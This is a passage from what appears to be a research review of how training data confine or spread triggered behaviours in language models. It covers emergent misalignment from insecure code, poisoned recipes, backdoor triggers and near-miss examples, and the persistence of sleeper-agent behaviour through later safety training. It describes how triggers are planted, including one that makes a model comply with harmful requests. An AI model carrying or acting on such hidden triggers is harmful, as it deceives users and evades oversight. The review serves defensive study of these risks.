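The clearest evidence on contrast examples comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with ordinary chat in proportions from 0% to 100%. The chat consisted of everyday requests for help, with answers written by GPT-4.1. The researchers trained at least three copies each of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on every mixture, then asked the eight usual questions with and without a coding-style system prompt. This prompt instructed the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string, the format for text in Python code.

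| Model | Insecure code in the data | Misaligned without the coding prompt | Misaligned with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Ordinary examples had a large effect on leakage even when they made up only a tenth of the data, but much less effect on misalignment when the prompt looked like code. For GPT-4o, reducing the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered the triggered misalignment rate by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained under the coding prompt when insecure code was only 5% of the data. The two-parameter calculation predicts roughly this pattern.

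The pattern is fairly well established, since it also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different developer, and when the researchers replaced the insecure code with bad advice about computer security. In the bad-advice version, the misalignment returned when they added "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to the questions. Few developers would think to test such an ordinary request as a trigger.

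Some individual questions gave odd results that the averages don't show. On one of the eight, which offers the model a single wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt fell at some points as the share of insecure code rose. On other questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture or was almost absent until the share passed some threshold. To check whether this was noise, the researchers trained six copies at each of three mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the peaks and troughs did not overlap. They don't have an explanation, and the two-parameter calculation would not produce such curves.

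An 8-point rise on one question raises the average across eight questions by only 1 point, so a developer who halves the amount of bad data and sees the average fall can't conclude that the model has become safer on every question.

The chat examples also defined the trigger very loosely, because they differed from the insecure code in subject, format and type of request. The model could treat almost any sign of programming as the trigger. Misalignment rose sharply when Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions inside code for a web application, or inside a template with blanks to fill in. It rose less when they only added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. A model that had learned to misbehave when writing code could therefore also misbehave when a programmer asks for advice about a marriage.

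### Contrast examples that share the format

A natural remedy is to choose contrast examples that look more like the harmful ones, as the experiment with poisonous fish recipes did. GPT-4.1 generated 3,000 names of fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 names of other dishes, and a model then wrote recipes for them. The poisonous fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data, and the rest were safe recipes for the other dishes. For the test, the researchers wrote a second version of each of the eight usual questions with a fishing or sea theme.

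For the GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisonous recipes, which answered the ordinary questions normally, the researchers highlight three of the sea-themed twins:

| Sea-themed question | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| The user is bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| How to make a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Whom to invite from history to a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe, and the one about the maritime industry doesn't mention fish. The behaviour had spread from fish dishes to the sea in general.

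The design of the data suggests why. Every training example was a recipe, whether safe or poisonous, so only the presence of fish predicted the poison. Someone describing the dataset would probably say that the model learned to poison fish recipes, which involves two conditions, fish and recipes. But the data included no ordinary conversations about fishing, which would have shown that both conditions were necessary. Dubiński and colleagues did not try adding such conversations, so this explanation is untested.

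The main text also reports the result a little too favourably. It says that ordinary questions produced no misalignment at any mixture, but the appendix describes misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 to several ordinary questions with only 10% poisonous recipes, and further spread at 30%. The zero figure is correct for GPT-4o at 20%, but not for both models at every mixture.

This leakage is surprising given the coding experiment, where GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1% on ordinary questions with 90% insecure code. The fish data had a far higher proportion of contrast examples but confined the misalignment less well. A likely reason is that chat examples resemble the ordinary test questions, while safe recipes don't, but we can't be sure because the experiments also differ in other ways. If this explanation is right, a developer needs contrast examples both near the boundary and across the general conversations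 where the behaviour would do the most damage.

### Near-miss examples

Security researchers encountered the boundary problem early, because a planted behaviour that is triggered by accident is easy to notice. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), the models identified people in photographs but misidentified anyone wearing a particular bandana. Other accessories sometimes caused the same error. The researchers added correctly labelled photographs of people in five different bandanas, retrained the models and tested them with 26 accessories. False triggering became much less common but did not disappear.

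In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language. They proposed measuring how often inputs without the full trigger set off the behaviour, and used near-miss examples to make this happen less often. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the trigger was a set of words that all had to appear in a text, and each near-miss example contained all but one of them and kept its correct label.

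Extending the log-odds calculation shows why leaving out one word is a useful test. Suppose a trigger has three words that each add the same amount, and together they raise the log-odds of the behaviour from −5 to +3. Each word then adds about 2.7, so any two bring the log-odds to about +0.3, and the behaviour appears 58% of the time when one word is missing. Ordinary examples don't prevent this because they contain none of the words.

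Near-miss examples with two words require a different solution. If the general tendency falls to log-odds of −21 and each word adds 8, two words give −5, a 0.7% chance of the behaviour, and three words still give +3, a 95% chance. Training can push the general tendency this low as long as the ordinary examples never show the behaviour. A model that adds up evidence can therefore learn that all the words are necessary, but only if its data include incomplete triggers without the behaviour.

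*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes an image generator trained with the phrase "I love diffusion", which was meant to make it add a certain patch to its pictures. At first, prompts with only some of these words also produced the patch. The researchers then put parts of the phrase in front of half the ordinary training prompts, after which only the complete phrase at the start of a prompt produced it.

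Language models can need more than one kind of near miss to keep a behaviour narrow. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) studied triggers with one part in the instruction and another in the text that the instruction applies to. Models trained only on triggered examples had very high rates of false triggering in almost every case tested. Adding examples with only part of the trigger did not cover every case, because the model also responded when the parts were in the wrong places. The researchers had to add examples of those misplaced parts too. Near misses seem to narrow a behaviour mainly in the particular ways that they differ from the full trigger.

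Some models learn a reasonably tight boundary without training examples that contain phrases similar to the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only after a fixed phrase. For every example with the phrase, the data included a harmful request without it, paired with a refusal. One such model complied 96% of the time with the phrase and never when the request had neither the phrase nor one like it. The matched refusals had prevented that leakage, but the model still complied 7% of the time after a similar-looking phrase.

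In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model on several batches made up entirely of triggered text. The model still behaved normally on ordinary text but became more likely to respond to similar-looking triggers. This error faded quickly once ordinary pretraining resumed. A run of only triggered examples can apparently make a model worse at telling the trigger from similar text, even when it has already seen a huge amount of ordinary text.

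### Fixed wording and salience

If a trigger phrase never varies in training, a model can learn to rely on its exact words. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that "tell me seriously" changed a model's classification of texts 99.23% of the time, while "seriously" alone did so 20.94% of the time. In other tests, keeping more of the original words raised the rate, which is consistent with each word contributing something. Some of the 20.94% may be ordinary misclassifications, so it is an upper limit on how much the single word contributed.

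Longer triggers also activate by accident less often. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the rate of false activations on ordinary queries fell from about 1% with a one-word trigger to about 0.1% with four or five words. This rate measures how rarely ordinary users type the combination, and is little evidence of how the model responds to inputs that nearly match it.

Fixed wording is a drawback when the developer wants the model to respond to a meaning. Varying the wording may produce a trigger that works on paraphrases, but it may also cause more leakage, as in several of the inoculation replications.

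Salience is harder to assess because the experiments rarely measure it separately from the results it is supposed to explain. Internal measurements of overlap support the idea, but it is still more useful as an explanation than as something a developer can set.

### The number of triggered examples

Souly and colleagues found little sign that a large number of contrast examples stops a model from learning the exception. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The number of triggered examples mattered far more than their share of the data. At all three dataset sizes, the model switched language more than 80% of the time once the data contained somewhere between 50 and 90 triggered examples.

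The Llama experiment on harmful requests gave a similar result, but the researchers varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless data and kept the number of matched refusals equal to the number of triggered examples. The result therefore shows that a developer can add plenty of unrelated data without losing the exception. The exception might not survive a hundred matched refusals for every triggered example.

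The number of examples needed depends on the training setting. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, the German switch took about 20 examples instead of 90. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

Extra triggered examples can also widen the range of situations in which the behaviour appears, as they did with Lelle's RFC citations. A developer who adds triggered examples to make an exception more reliable should expect more near misses too, unless the data include enough examples to limit them.

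The behaviour that contrast examples teach may also spread to other prompts. After fine-tuning, one of the Llama models refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, compared with 6% for the original model. Most of this increase probably had another cause, since a model fine-tuned without any triggered data refused 29%. The remaining 10 points could easily be due to chance, because the test had only about 100 questions. But if an exception's contrast examples are refusals, too many of them could make the model unhelpful everywhere else.

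### Who wrote the responses

Developers can also choose whether the training responses come from the model being trained (*on-policy* data) or from another model (off-policy data). To compare the two, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and handle everything else truthfully. They then trained each model on either its own answers or the other's, with the same instruction in place.

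Training a model on exactly what it would have written changes almost nothing, so the researchers gave it something to learn by discarding every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". They kept 6,000 questions for which both GPT-4.1 and Qwen had produced a usable answer. When asked the eight usual questions with the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. With two similar instructions, one of which asked for right answers, the version trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers.

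Further runs used DeepSeek-V3.1, a longer instruction and other filters:

| Model and set-up | Trained on its own responses | Trained on another model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, short instruction | 11.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, short instruction | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, short instruction, different filter | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, long instruction | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, long instruction | 15.1% | 16.1% |

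On-policy data helped Qwen in only one of its three runs. The filters may explain part of this. The rule about the letter "a" removed 78% of Qwen's answers, so the remaining answers were not typical of how it writes. The other filter removed 55%, and on-policy data helped in that run. Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that the second filter made the other model's responses less typical, but the rate for those responses hardly changed, and the improvement came from Qwen's own responses.

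A more careful experiment supports the idea that the predictability of the responses matters, rather than who wrote them. Five models answered the same 5,062 questions, and the researchers ranked the five answers to each question by their probability under the model being trained. DeepSeek's misalignment under the training instruction was 0.2% with the most probable answers, 8.7% with the fourth most probable and 7.4% with the least probable. Qwen's rose from 2.7% with the most probable answers to 15.8% with the fourth most probable. This is the firmest evidence on the source of responses, because the experiment included three runs at every rank and both models showed the same general trend.

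However, the benefit depended on including the instruction in training. When the researchers trained DeepSeek on the same ranked answers without the instruction and then tested it with the instruction, misalignment was between 17.9% and 24.9%, and training on the more probable answers did not reduce it. An experiment with insecure code shows the same dependence. GPT-4.1 wrote the code in reply to requests that explained it was for a class on security. When the training prompts kept this explanation, the trained model gave no misaligned answers even to questions with a similar classroom framing, compared with 8.0% for a model trained on code written by Claude. When the researchers replaced the explanation with a plain request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 28.7% of ordinary questions, even though it had written the code.

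The plain version used code that GPT-4.1 would probably not have written in reply to the plain request. Whether a response is on-policy depends on the prompt, and a model can't produce typical examples of something it doesn't yet do. A developer who wants on-policy examples of a new exception must first ask the model for it, and the benefit seems to depend on leaving that request in the training data. On-policy responses therefore add little support to the claim that unexplained examples can keep a behaviour narrow. They mainly help when an instruction or explanation has already made the behaviour expected.

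### What the behaviour implies about character

Some behaviours may be harder to confine than others because of what they imply about whoever produces them. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) propose that inoculation prompting breaks an association, learned in pretraining, between a behaviour and general misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues build on this proposal and suggest that inoculation prompting works less well when the association is stronger. In support, they point out that inoculated models named Hitler almost 100% of the time under the training instruction, while misalignment reached 31% for insecure code and 11.6% for wrong trivia answers with on-policy data.

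The first figure is how often a model gives Hitler's name, while the other two are rates of misaligned answers. When the researchers asked the Hitler models the usual eight questions under the training instruction, only 13% of answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on trivia answers written by another model. The persona with the worst associations therefore didn't produce the highest rate of misaligned answers. The datasets also differ greatly in size, with 90 answers for Hitler and 6,000 for trivia.

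The hypothesis is still plausible, since Nadaf found that harmful training acts through distinctions the model already makes between reckless and careful speakers. A proper test would vary only the behaviour and keep the instruction, the source of the responses and the number of examples fixed. If the hypothesis is right, many safety exceptions should be easier to confine than insecure code, because an exception such as giving a doctor more detail does not suggest malice. That result would not remove the concern in Claude's constitution about a rule that suggests self-protection. None of these experiments measured how strongly a model associates an ordinary safety rule with a trait like self-protection.

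### The features compared

| Feature of the training data | What it mainly changes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat among the examples | Greatly reduces leakage, has less effect on triggered misalignment | Strong for emergent misalignment, with several models and two harmful datasets |
| Contrast examples in the same format | Show which feature marks the exception, may leave general chat unprotected | Moderate, from one dataset and two models |
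| Near-miss examples | Narrow the boundary along the dimensions they vary | Fairly strong for phrases and passwords, little evidence for real situations |
| Meaning of the trigger | Lets the behaviour spread to related topics | Moderate, with large differences between models |
| Salience of the trigger | Should reduce leakage when contrast examples are missing | Indirect, because few experiments measure salience separately |
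| Fixed wording | Can confine a behaviour to particular words, but weakens the response to paraphrases | Moderate, with some contrary results |
| More triggered examples | Make the behaviour reliable, can also widen the boundary | Strong for reliability, weaker for the boundary |
| Responses typical of the model | Can reduce breadth when the prompt already asks for the behaviour | Moderate, with no reliable benefit in every model |
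| Weak association with bad character | May reduce breadth | Weak, a hypothesis without a controlled test |

### A worked case: dosing information for clinicians

Suppose a developer wants to use these features to teach an assistant, through bare examples, when to give fuller dosing information. The assistant should normally answer questions about medicines with general information and suggest checking with a pharmacist or doctor. On a platform that verifies its users as clinicians, it should give more detail, such as how to adjust a dose for a patient with poor kidney function.

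The triggered examples would pair a system prompt identifying the verified platform with dosing questions and full answers. They should cover many medicines and types of patient, or the model might learn the behaviour for only a few drugs. The wording of the system prompt should vary if hospitals will write their own. The contrast examples would include the same dosing questions put to a general-purpose assistant, with the usual answers, and a broad range of ordinary conversations unrelated to medicine.

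Near misses take more thought. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a useful pattern for finding them. Its trigger is a scene, a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, and its test prompts remove the cat, the chase, the butterfly or the yard. The clinicians' exception can be broken down in a similar way:

| What changes | Example | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
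| Nothing | A dosing question on the verified platform | Full dosing information |
| The verification | A dosing question on a forum for clinicians that doesn't check who they are | Usual answer |
| The audience | A dosing question on a site that verifies its users' identity but serves patients | Usual answer |
| The source of the claim | A user of a general assistant says that they are a nurse, or pastes in text saying that the platform is verified | Usual answer |
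| The request | A question about a contract or a family argument on the verified platform | Usual answer |

The last row is there because of the fish recipes. If the platform appears in training only with dosing questions, no example shows that the platform alone isn't enough to change the model's behaviour. The model might then become blunter or less careful about everything a clinician asks. Examples of other conversations on the platform would limit this, but contrast examples from other platforms can't.

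The developer should reserve some kinds of near miss for testing, because a low rate of the behaviour on variations the model has already seen would not show that it had learned the intended boundary. The tests should also check whether the model wrongly withholds the information when a real clinicians' platform describes itself in an unfamiliar way.

### Where the analogy with a planted phrase breaks down

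A developer could make the clinicians' case almost identical to a trigger experiment by having the platform check each user's credentials and then insert a fixed marker into the system prompt, like the access-control marker that Li and colleagues tested. The platform, rather than the model, would then make the difficult judgement about who counts as a clinician. The evidence from passwords and planted phrases would apply quite directly, although the developer would still have to check how broadly the model applies the behaviour.

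Without such a marker, the model has to rely on descriptions, which may be false. It can detect whether a phrase is in the prompt, but it can't verify a claim in the prompt that a platform verifies its users. If two prompts use the same words but the claim is true in only one, no number of training examples could teach the model to tell them apart. The developer can only teach it which sources of such a claim to trust.

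Near misses are also much harder to list. A three-word trigger has just six incomplete versions, three with one word and three with two. Suppose the clinicians' exception has four conditions: a platform for clinicians, verification, a trustworthy source for the claim and a question about dosing. At least one condition is missing in 15 combinations, and each of these can appear in countless forms. Experience with composite triggers suggests that a model may exploit a dimension the developer forgot to vary, and in a real context the developer may not know all the dimensions.

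A planted phrase also usually has one correct response, whereas on the clinicians' platform the model still has to make an exception when a question suggests that the user is asking about themselves and may be in danger. That takes judgement about the conversation, which the model doesn't gain by confining the behaviour to the platform. Members of the public who want the fuller answer will also try different claims until one works, so a low average rate of false triggering on ordinary questions would be less reassuring than it is for a phrase nobody knows.

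A developer could test the analogy directly by teaching the same dosing behaviour to three sets of models and changing only the trigger. The first set would learn it from a fixed marker, the second from varied descriptions of a verified platform, and the third from signs in the conversation that the user is a clinician. All three would get the same number of triggered, contrast and near-miss examples, and the tests would use types of near miss that none of them had seen. If leakage and missed cases stayed low in all three sets, the evidence from planted phrases would apply to real exceptions much better than it does now. If they rose steadily from the first set to the third, bare examples would look adequate for markers but less so the more a model has to interpret the condition.

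## Safety training applied after the trigger has been learned

Developers usually keep training a model on more data after it has learned an exception, including safety training meant to make the model behave well in general. The counterargument from triggers depends on the exception staying confined throughout. The best-known evidence on this is the 2024 study of sleeper agents. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as finding that triggered malicious behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training under some conditions.

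### What survival shows

A triggered behaviour can survive safety training for more than one reason. The behaviour may resist correction, or the training may never have addressed it. For example, if a developer trains the "harbour lantern" model on thousands more English questions with English answers, none of them shows what should follow the phrase. In the two-parameter calculation, such training leaves the link between trigger and behaviour unchanged. Adversarial training uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, but it has the same gap if none of those prompts contains the trigger.

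A developer can test for missing coverage by adding the trigger to the later training and pairing it with normal answers. If missing coverage was the problem, a modest number of these examples should remove the behaviour. If the behaviour survives, or keeps returning in response to slightly different triggers, its persistence has another cause.

Persistence also differs from containment, because it depends only on how often the behaviour occurs with the trigger, before and after later training. If the French model ends up answering in French 98% of the time after the phrase and 30% of the time without it, the behaviour has persisted but is no longer contained. If the two rates are 2% and 0%, the behaviour has not spread beyond the trigger, but it has almost disappeared. The counterargument needs both persistence and containment, so a study that reports only how often the triggered behaviour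 survives supports only the first.

### Ordinary chat after insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues measured both rates in a model that had learned its trigger by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, which made it broadly misaligned, and then trained separate copies on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful chat. A developer who found that a model had become misaligned would do roughly the same. They ran each version three times and asked the eight usual questions 100 times per run, with and without the system prompt that requests a Python string.

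After training on 10,000 chat examples, the model passed the standard tests. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and it scored about the same as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, all on two of the eight questions.

That rate amounts to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. The paper variously gives the rate without the coding prompt as a tenth of this, as 0.1% and as 0%, which would be two answers at most. A difference between ten and two would be fairly unlikely by chance if all the answers were independent, but answers to the same question from the same copy are not, and a single odd copy could account for several of the misaligned ones. If two questions produced all the misaligned answers, the average rate on those two was about 1.6%. Dubiński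 and colleagues call this "substantial", which seems too strong.

The remaining misalignment is more believable because replications found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and with ordinary examples from a different dataset. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after training on about 43,000 chat examples. Other signs of programming, such as a template with blanks to fill in, also produced more misalignment than the plain questions. It is therefore fairly likely that some conditional misalignment survives this kind of training, at least in these models.

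When 90% of its training data was insecure code, GPT-4o reached 25.0% misalignment under the same prompt. Triggered misalignment was more than 98% lower than that when 10,000 chat examples followed the insecure code, so this is a poor example of a behaviour that safety training can't remove. However, Dubiński and colleagues point to experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which much more misalignment remained. The models in those experiments had learned to cheat on tasks during realistic reinforcement learning.

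The order of training seems to have made a great difference. When the researchers mixed chat into the data from the start, the triggered rate was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, but the triggered behaviour almost disappeared when the chat came afterwards. One likely reason is that a mixture includes insecure code until training ends, whereas a later stage of pure chat contains nothing to maintain the bad behaviour.

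The chat may also have covered the triggered inputs better than it seems. A test prompt with the trigger still contained an ordinary question, such as what to do when bored, and the coding prompt changed only the setting. Training on ordinary questions could therefore affect much of how the model handled the triggered ones. Later training can partly cover triggered inputs, and so weaken the triggered behaviour, without including the trigger.

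### A residue that came from the safety data

An attempt to repeat this experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model shows how easily a researcher could misread the misalignment that remains after further training. The experimenter took a copy that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice and trained it on 10,000 of the chat examples that Dubiński and colleagues had used. On 20 questions, most of them requests for practical advice, the misalignment rate fell from 59.6% to 8.3%. When the experimenter replaced the default system prompt with "You are an assistant", the rate was only 2.5%.

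Most of this apparent conditional residue of the medical training could have come from the chat data. A control trained on the chat examples but not on the bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the default system prompt and 1.1% with the shorter one. The gap between 8.3% and 6.3% is small enough to be chance.

The trigger was the default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant". Qwen's software adds this text whenever the developer supplies no system prompt, so it had appeared in all 10,000 chat examples. In a larger test of the control, with 26 questions and three training runs, the misalignment rate was 5.0% to 5.4% with this prompt and 1.1% to 2.1% with a version that omitted the model's name and maker. The original model gave no misaligned answers with either prompt.

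The evidence for the effect has some weaknesses. The default prompt made the control's answers less coherent, and the usual scoring excludes incoherent answers. Including them reduced the gap in the first run from 2.9 to 1.7 percentage points. There was almost no gap on the eight usual questions, and nearly all of the effect came from 18 questions the experimenter wrote.

It is also unclear why ordinary chat made the model worse. Many of the chat examples were longer conversations in which only the last answer was new, and some of the older answers may have been harmful. Or training on so many examples may have undone some of Qwen's earlier safety training. In either case, the fair comparison for a residue is with a model trained only on the later data. Dubiński and colleagues compare their 0.41% with the original model, which gave no misaligned answers.

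### Realignment and the length of answers

Other evidence suggested that later training could not only remove misalignment but also make a model resistant to it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by repeatedly misaligning and realigning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. In one version, they trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again.

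The model became misaligned during the first stage, but training on just 40 safe examples greatly reduced its misalignment rate. It then stayed aligned when the researchers trained it on the risky answers again. From these first results, a developer could have concluded that a small amount of safety training removes misalignment and prevents it from returning.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They rewrote each safe answer to be about as long as its risky counterpart and repeated the experiment. This time they could misalign the realigned model again, so the apparent protection had depended on the difference in length.

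The evidence about the speed of realignment is less clear than the evidence about protection. According to the paper's abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. But the caption of the chart for the length-matched data still describes rapid realignment, and the discussion of that experiment gives no rates. Both findings come mainly from one base model and one subject, although Rao and colleagues report similar trends with medical advice.

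Length may have mattered because it worked as a hidden trigger. A model trained on short risky answers and long safe ones can learn to associate length with safety. After the safe stage, it would tend to write long answers, and their length could keep the advice safe. The researchers didn't test this by forcing the model to write long or short answers and comparing the results. Saxena's tags raise a similar problem, because the misalignment might have depended on what the model had just written rather than on the user's request.

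Rao and colleagues didn't test any triggers in the prompt, so their results don't directly explain the residue after insecure code. But they suggest testing a second stage of harmless code, similar in length and format to the insecure code. The chat answers differed from the insecure code in length, format and subject as well as harmfulness, and any of these differences might have contributed to the drop in misalignment. Using harmless code would show how much of the drop came from the change in behaviour alone.

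### Training with the trigger restored

If a behaviour persists because later training doesn't cover its trigger, the obvious remedy is to include the trigger in that training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* for models that had learned to misbehave under an inoculation prompt. They used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. Here the two versions differed only in whether the inoculation prompt was present.

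The researchers used one Llama model and two Qwen models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They first trained the models on harmful data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, with a system prompt that described the bad habit and told the model to be helpful and harmless otherwise. As intended, the models behaved well without this system prompt, but restoring it brought the misalignment back.

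To repair the inoculated model, the researchers collected 200 answers it gave without the system prompt, then trained it to give the same answers to the same questions with the prompt restored. In one version, they first discarded any answers that a judge considered misaligned. After the training, misalignment with the system prompt was near zero in all three models, and it remained near zero without the prompt. The training also reduced misalignment when the researchers reworded the prompt or evoked the same behaviour indirectly.

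These results suggest that the behaviour persisted because earlier training had never corrected it with the trigger present. The examples did not explain why the model should ignore the system prompt, so unexplained examples can remove a triggered behaviour as well as teach one. The correction also seems to have extended to prompts outside the 200 examples, which makes it less likely that the behaviour had simply shifted to a slightly different trigger.

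However, the test was too small to detect misalignment that remained at a low rate. Gautam and colleagues sampled five answers to each of the eight usual questions, which gave 40 answers per system prompt for each combination of model and dataset. Even if none of the 40 were misaligned, the true rate could be as high as 7%. At the 0.41% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found, a sample of 40 would usually contain no misaligned answers. The two studies therefore can't show whether 200 examples with the trigger work better than 10,000 without it.

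This kind of training would also remove an exception that a developer wanted to keep. Applied to the clinicians' platform, it would teach the model to give verified clinicians the same limited answers as everyone else. Later safety training needs to treat harmful and useful triggers differently, which requires the developer to know about both.

Another experiment by Gautam and colleagues shows that corrective training also has limits on where it applies. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, then tested whether biographical facts about a figure such as Hitler or Genghis Khan could lead it to adopt that person's outlook. The score ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers.

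| Position of the biographical facts | Before the calmness training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 52.6 | 62.5 |
| After the question | 77.8 | 48.0 |

The facts were the same in both cases, so only their position determined whether the training helped or did harm. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate calmly and treated facts placed after the question as an instruction to play a role. A developer who tested only the first arrangement would have seen an improvement and missed the harm.

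The paper also contradicts itself about another side effect of this training. The main text describes a change from 49% to 87% on a set of harmful requests as a rise in successful attacks, but the appendix describes the same figures as a rise in refusals, which would mean the model had become much safer. Until someone resolves this, the result can't count as evidence for either claim.

### Removing one of eight planted behaviours

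A stronger test of the missing-coverage explanation would compare later training with and without the trigger on otherwise identical data. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, did this with eight planted behaviours and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers were strings of three rare words, and the behaviours formed four pairs:

- continuing in French or in German
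- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

The researchers planted the behaviours by continuing the models' pretraining on web text, with each trigger in 1% of the samples. The two Gaperon models had learned their French and German triggers during their original pretraining. To remove a behaviour, the researchers trained on new web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger, followed by the text's normal continuation. A control received the same kind of text without triggers.

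Twenty training steps on the removal data suppressed the targeted behaviour. The control also ran for twenty steps, each covering 1,024 sequences of text, and left the planted behaviours as strong as before. The two kinds of training differed only in whether one sample in 100 contained a trigger, so this is good evidence that a behaviour can persist because later training doesn't include its trigger. It also shows that a behaviour can survive a good deal of further training and still be easy to remove. A longer control run might have weakened the behaviours somewhat, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary text never affects them.

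A difference in earlier training may explain why the planted behaviours persisted, while ordinary chat removed almost all of the triggered misalignment in the insecure-code experiment. The models with planted behaviours had been trained on plenty of ordinary text from the start, so they had already learned to behave normally without the triggers, and more ordinary text had little to correct. The insecure-code models had seen no ordinary examples during fine-tuning, so the later chat had a large general shift to reverse. The two-parameter calculation predicts this difference, though the experiments also differed in their models, data and length of training.

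Removing one behaviour often suppressed others too. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German behaviour or either of the two behaviours involving capitals and lower case also suppressed the French one, while removing the sentence about Bob left it almost unchanged. These effects were usually mutual, except with the two fixed sentences. Removing the fixed sentences weakened some behaviours from the other pairs, but the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time after behaviours from those pairs were removed.

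The effect also occurred between behaviours learned at different stages of training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either of the language behaviours learned in pretraining removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case behaviour, which the researchers had planted later, and removing the lower-case behaviour weakened the language behaviours.

There are two main explanations for this spread. Some behaviours may depend on the same parts of the network, as the Gaperon triggers' use of existing language components suggests. Or the model may have learned a general rule to ignore strings of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that all their triggers have this form and that this could partly explain the results. The general rule can't easily be the whole explanation, because it should also have stopped the fixed sentences. It could still have contributed if the model had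 learned those sentences too firmly for a partial effect to stop them.

To look for shared internal changes, the researchers measured how far each removal shifted the activations in each component of the network when a given trigger was present. They compared these shifts with those from removing that trigger's own behaviour. The more similar the shifts were, the less of the behaviour remained. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.875 to 0.945 across the Llama and Qwen models, and the larger Gaperon model had a correlation of 0.721. The measure therefore tracks removal well, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because two models that have both stopped switching to French will probably process the French trigger in similar ways, whatever made them stop.

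Bouger and colleagues propose using this spread as a defence. Developers would plant known triggers and then remove them, hoping to remove unknown ones too. This wouldn't be reliable, because the fixed sentences survived. The spread also puts useful exceptions at risk, since a developer who removes one harmful behaviour could unintentionally weaken a safety exception.

### Phrases, dates and kinds of user

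These results concern phrases that ordinary text almost never contains. Later training may include many inputs that satisfy or nearly satisfy other kinds of trigger, such as a date after a certain year or a user who works in medicine. If triggered behaviours survive in large part because later training doesn't cover their triggers, behaviours with these other triggers should tend to fade sooner, or their boundaries should shift, when later examples show the model behaving normally in those situations. However, deliberately removing them could be harder, because a developer would have to cover many ways of expressing the same condition instead of one fixed string.

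For the clinicians' exception, the danger may therefore be that later safety training removes it unintentionally, whereas the danger with sleeper agents is that the triggered behaviour survives. Later safety training could easily include medical questions with cautious answers, including questions from people who mention working in a hospital. Those examples might teach the model to be cautious on the verified platform too. To prevent this, the developer could include some of the original triggered examples and their near misses in the later training, then measure the rates again with and without the trigger.

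## Unplanned confinement in production models

Researchers planted most of the triggers described so far or created them in small fine-tuning runs. Developers have also found context-dependent behaviour in models trained for release, where nobody intended a trigger. In several of these cases, good conduct was confined to an ordinary chat setting, which acted as the trigger.

Production models are trained on far larger and more varied data than the models in planted-trigger experiments, so these cases better show what happens in practice. They are weaker evidence about causes, because companies rarely publish their training data or train a comparison model without the suspected cause.

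### Claude 4 in chat and with tools

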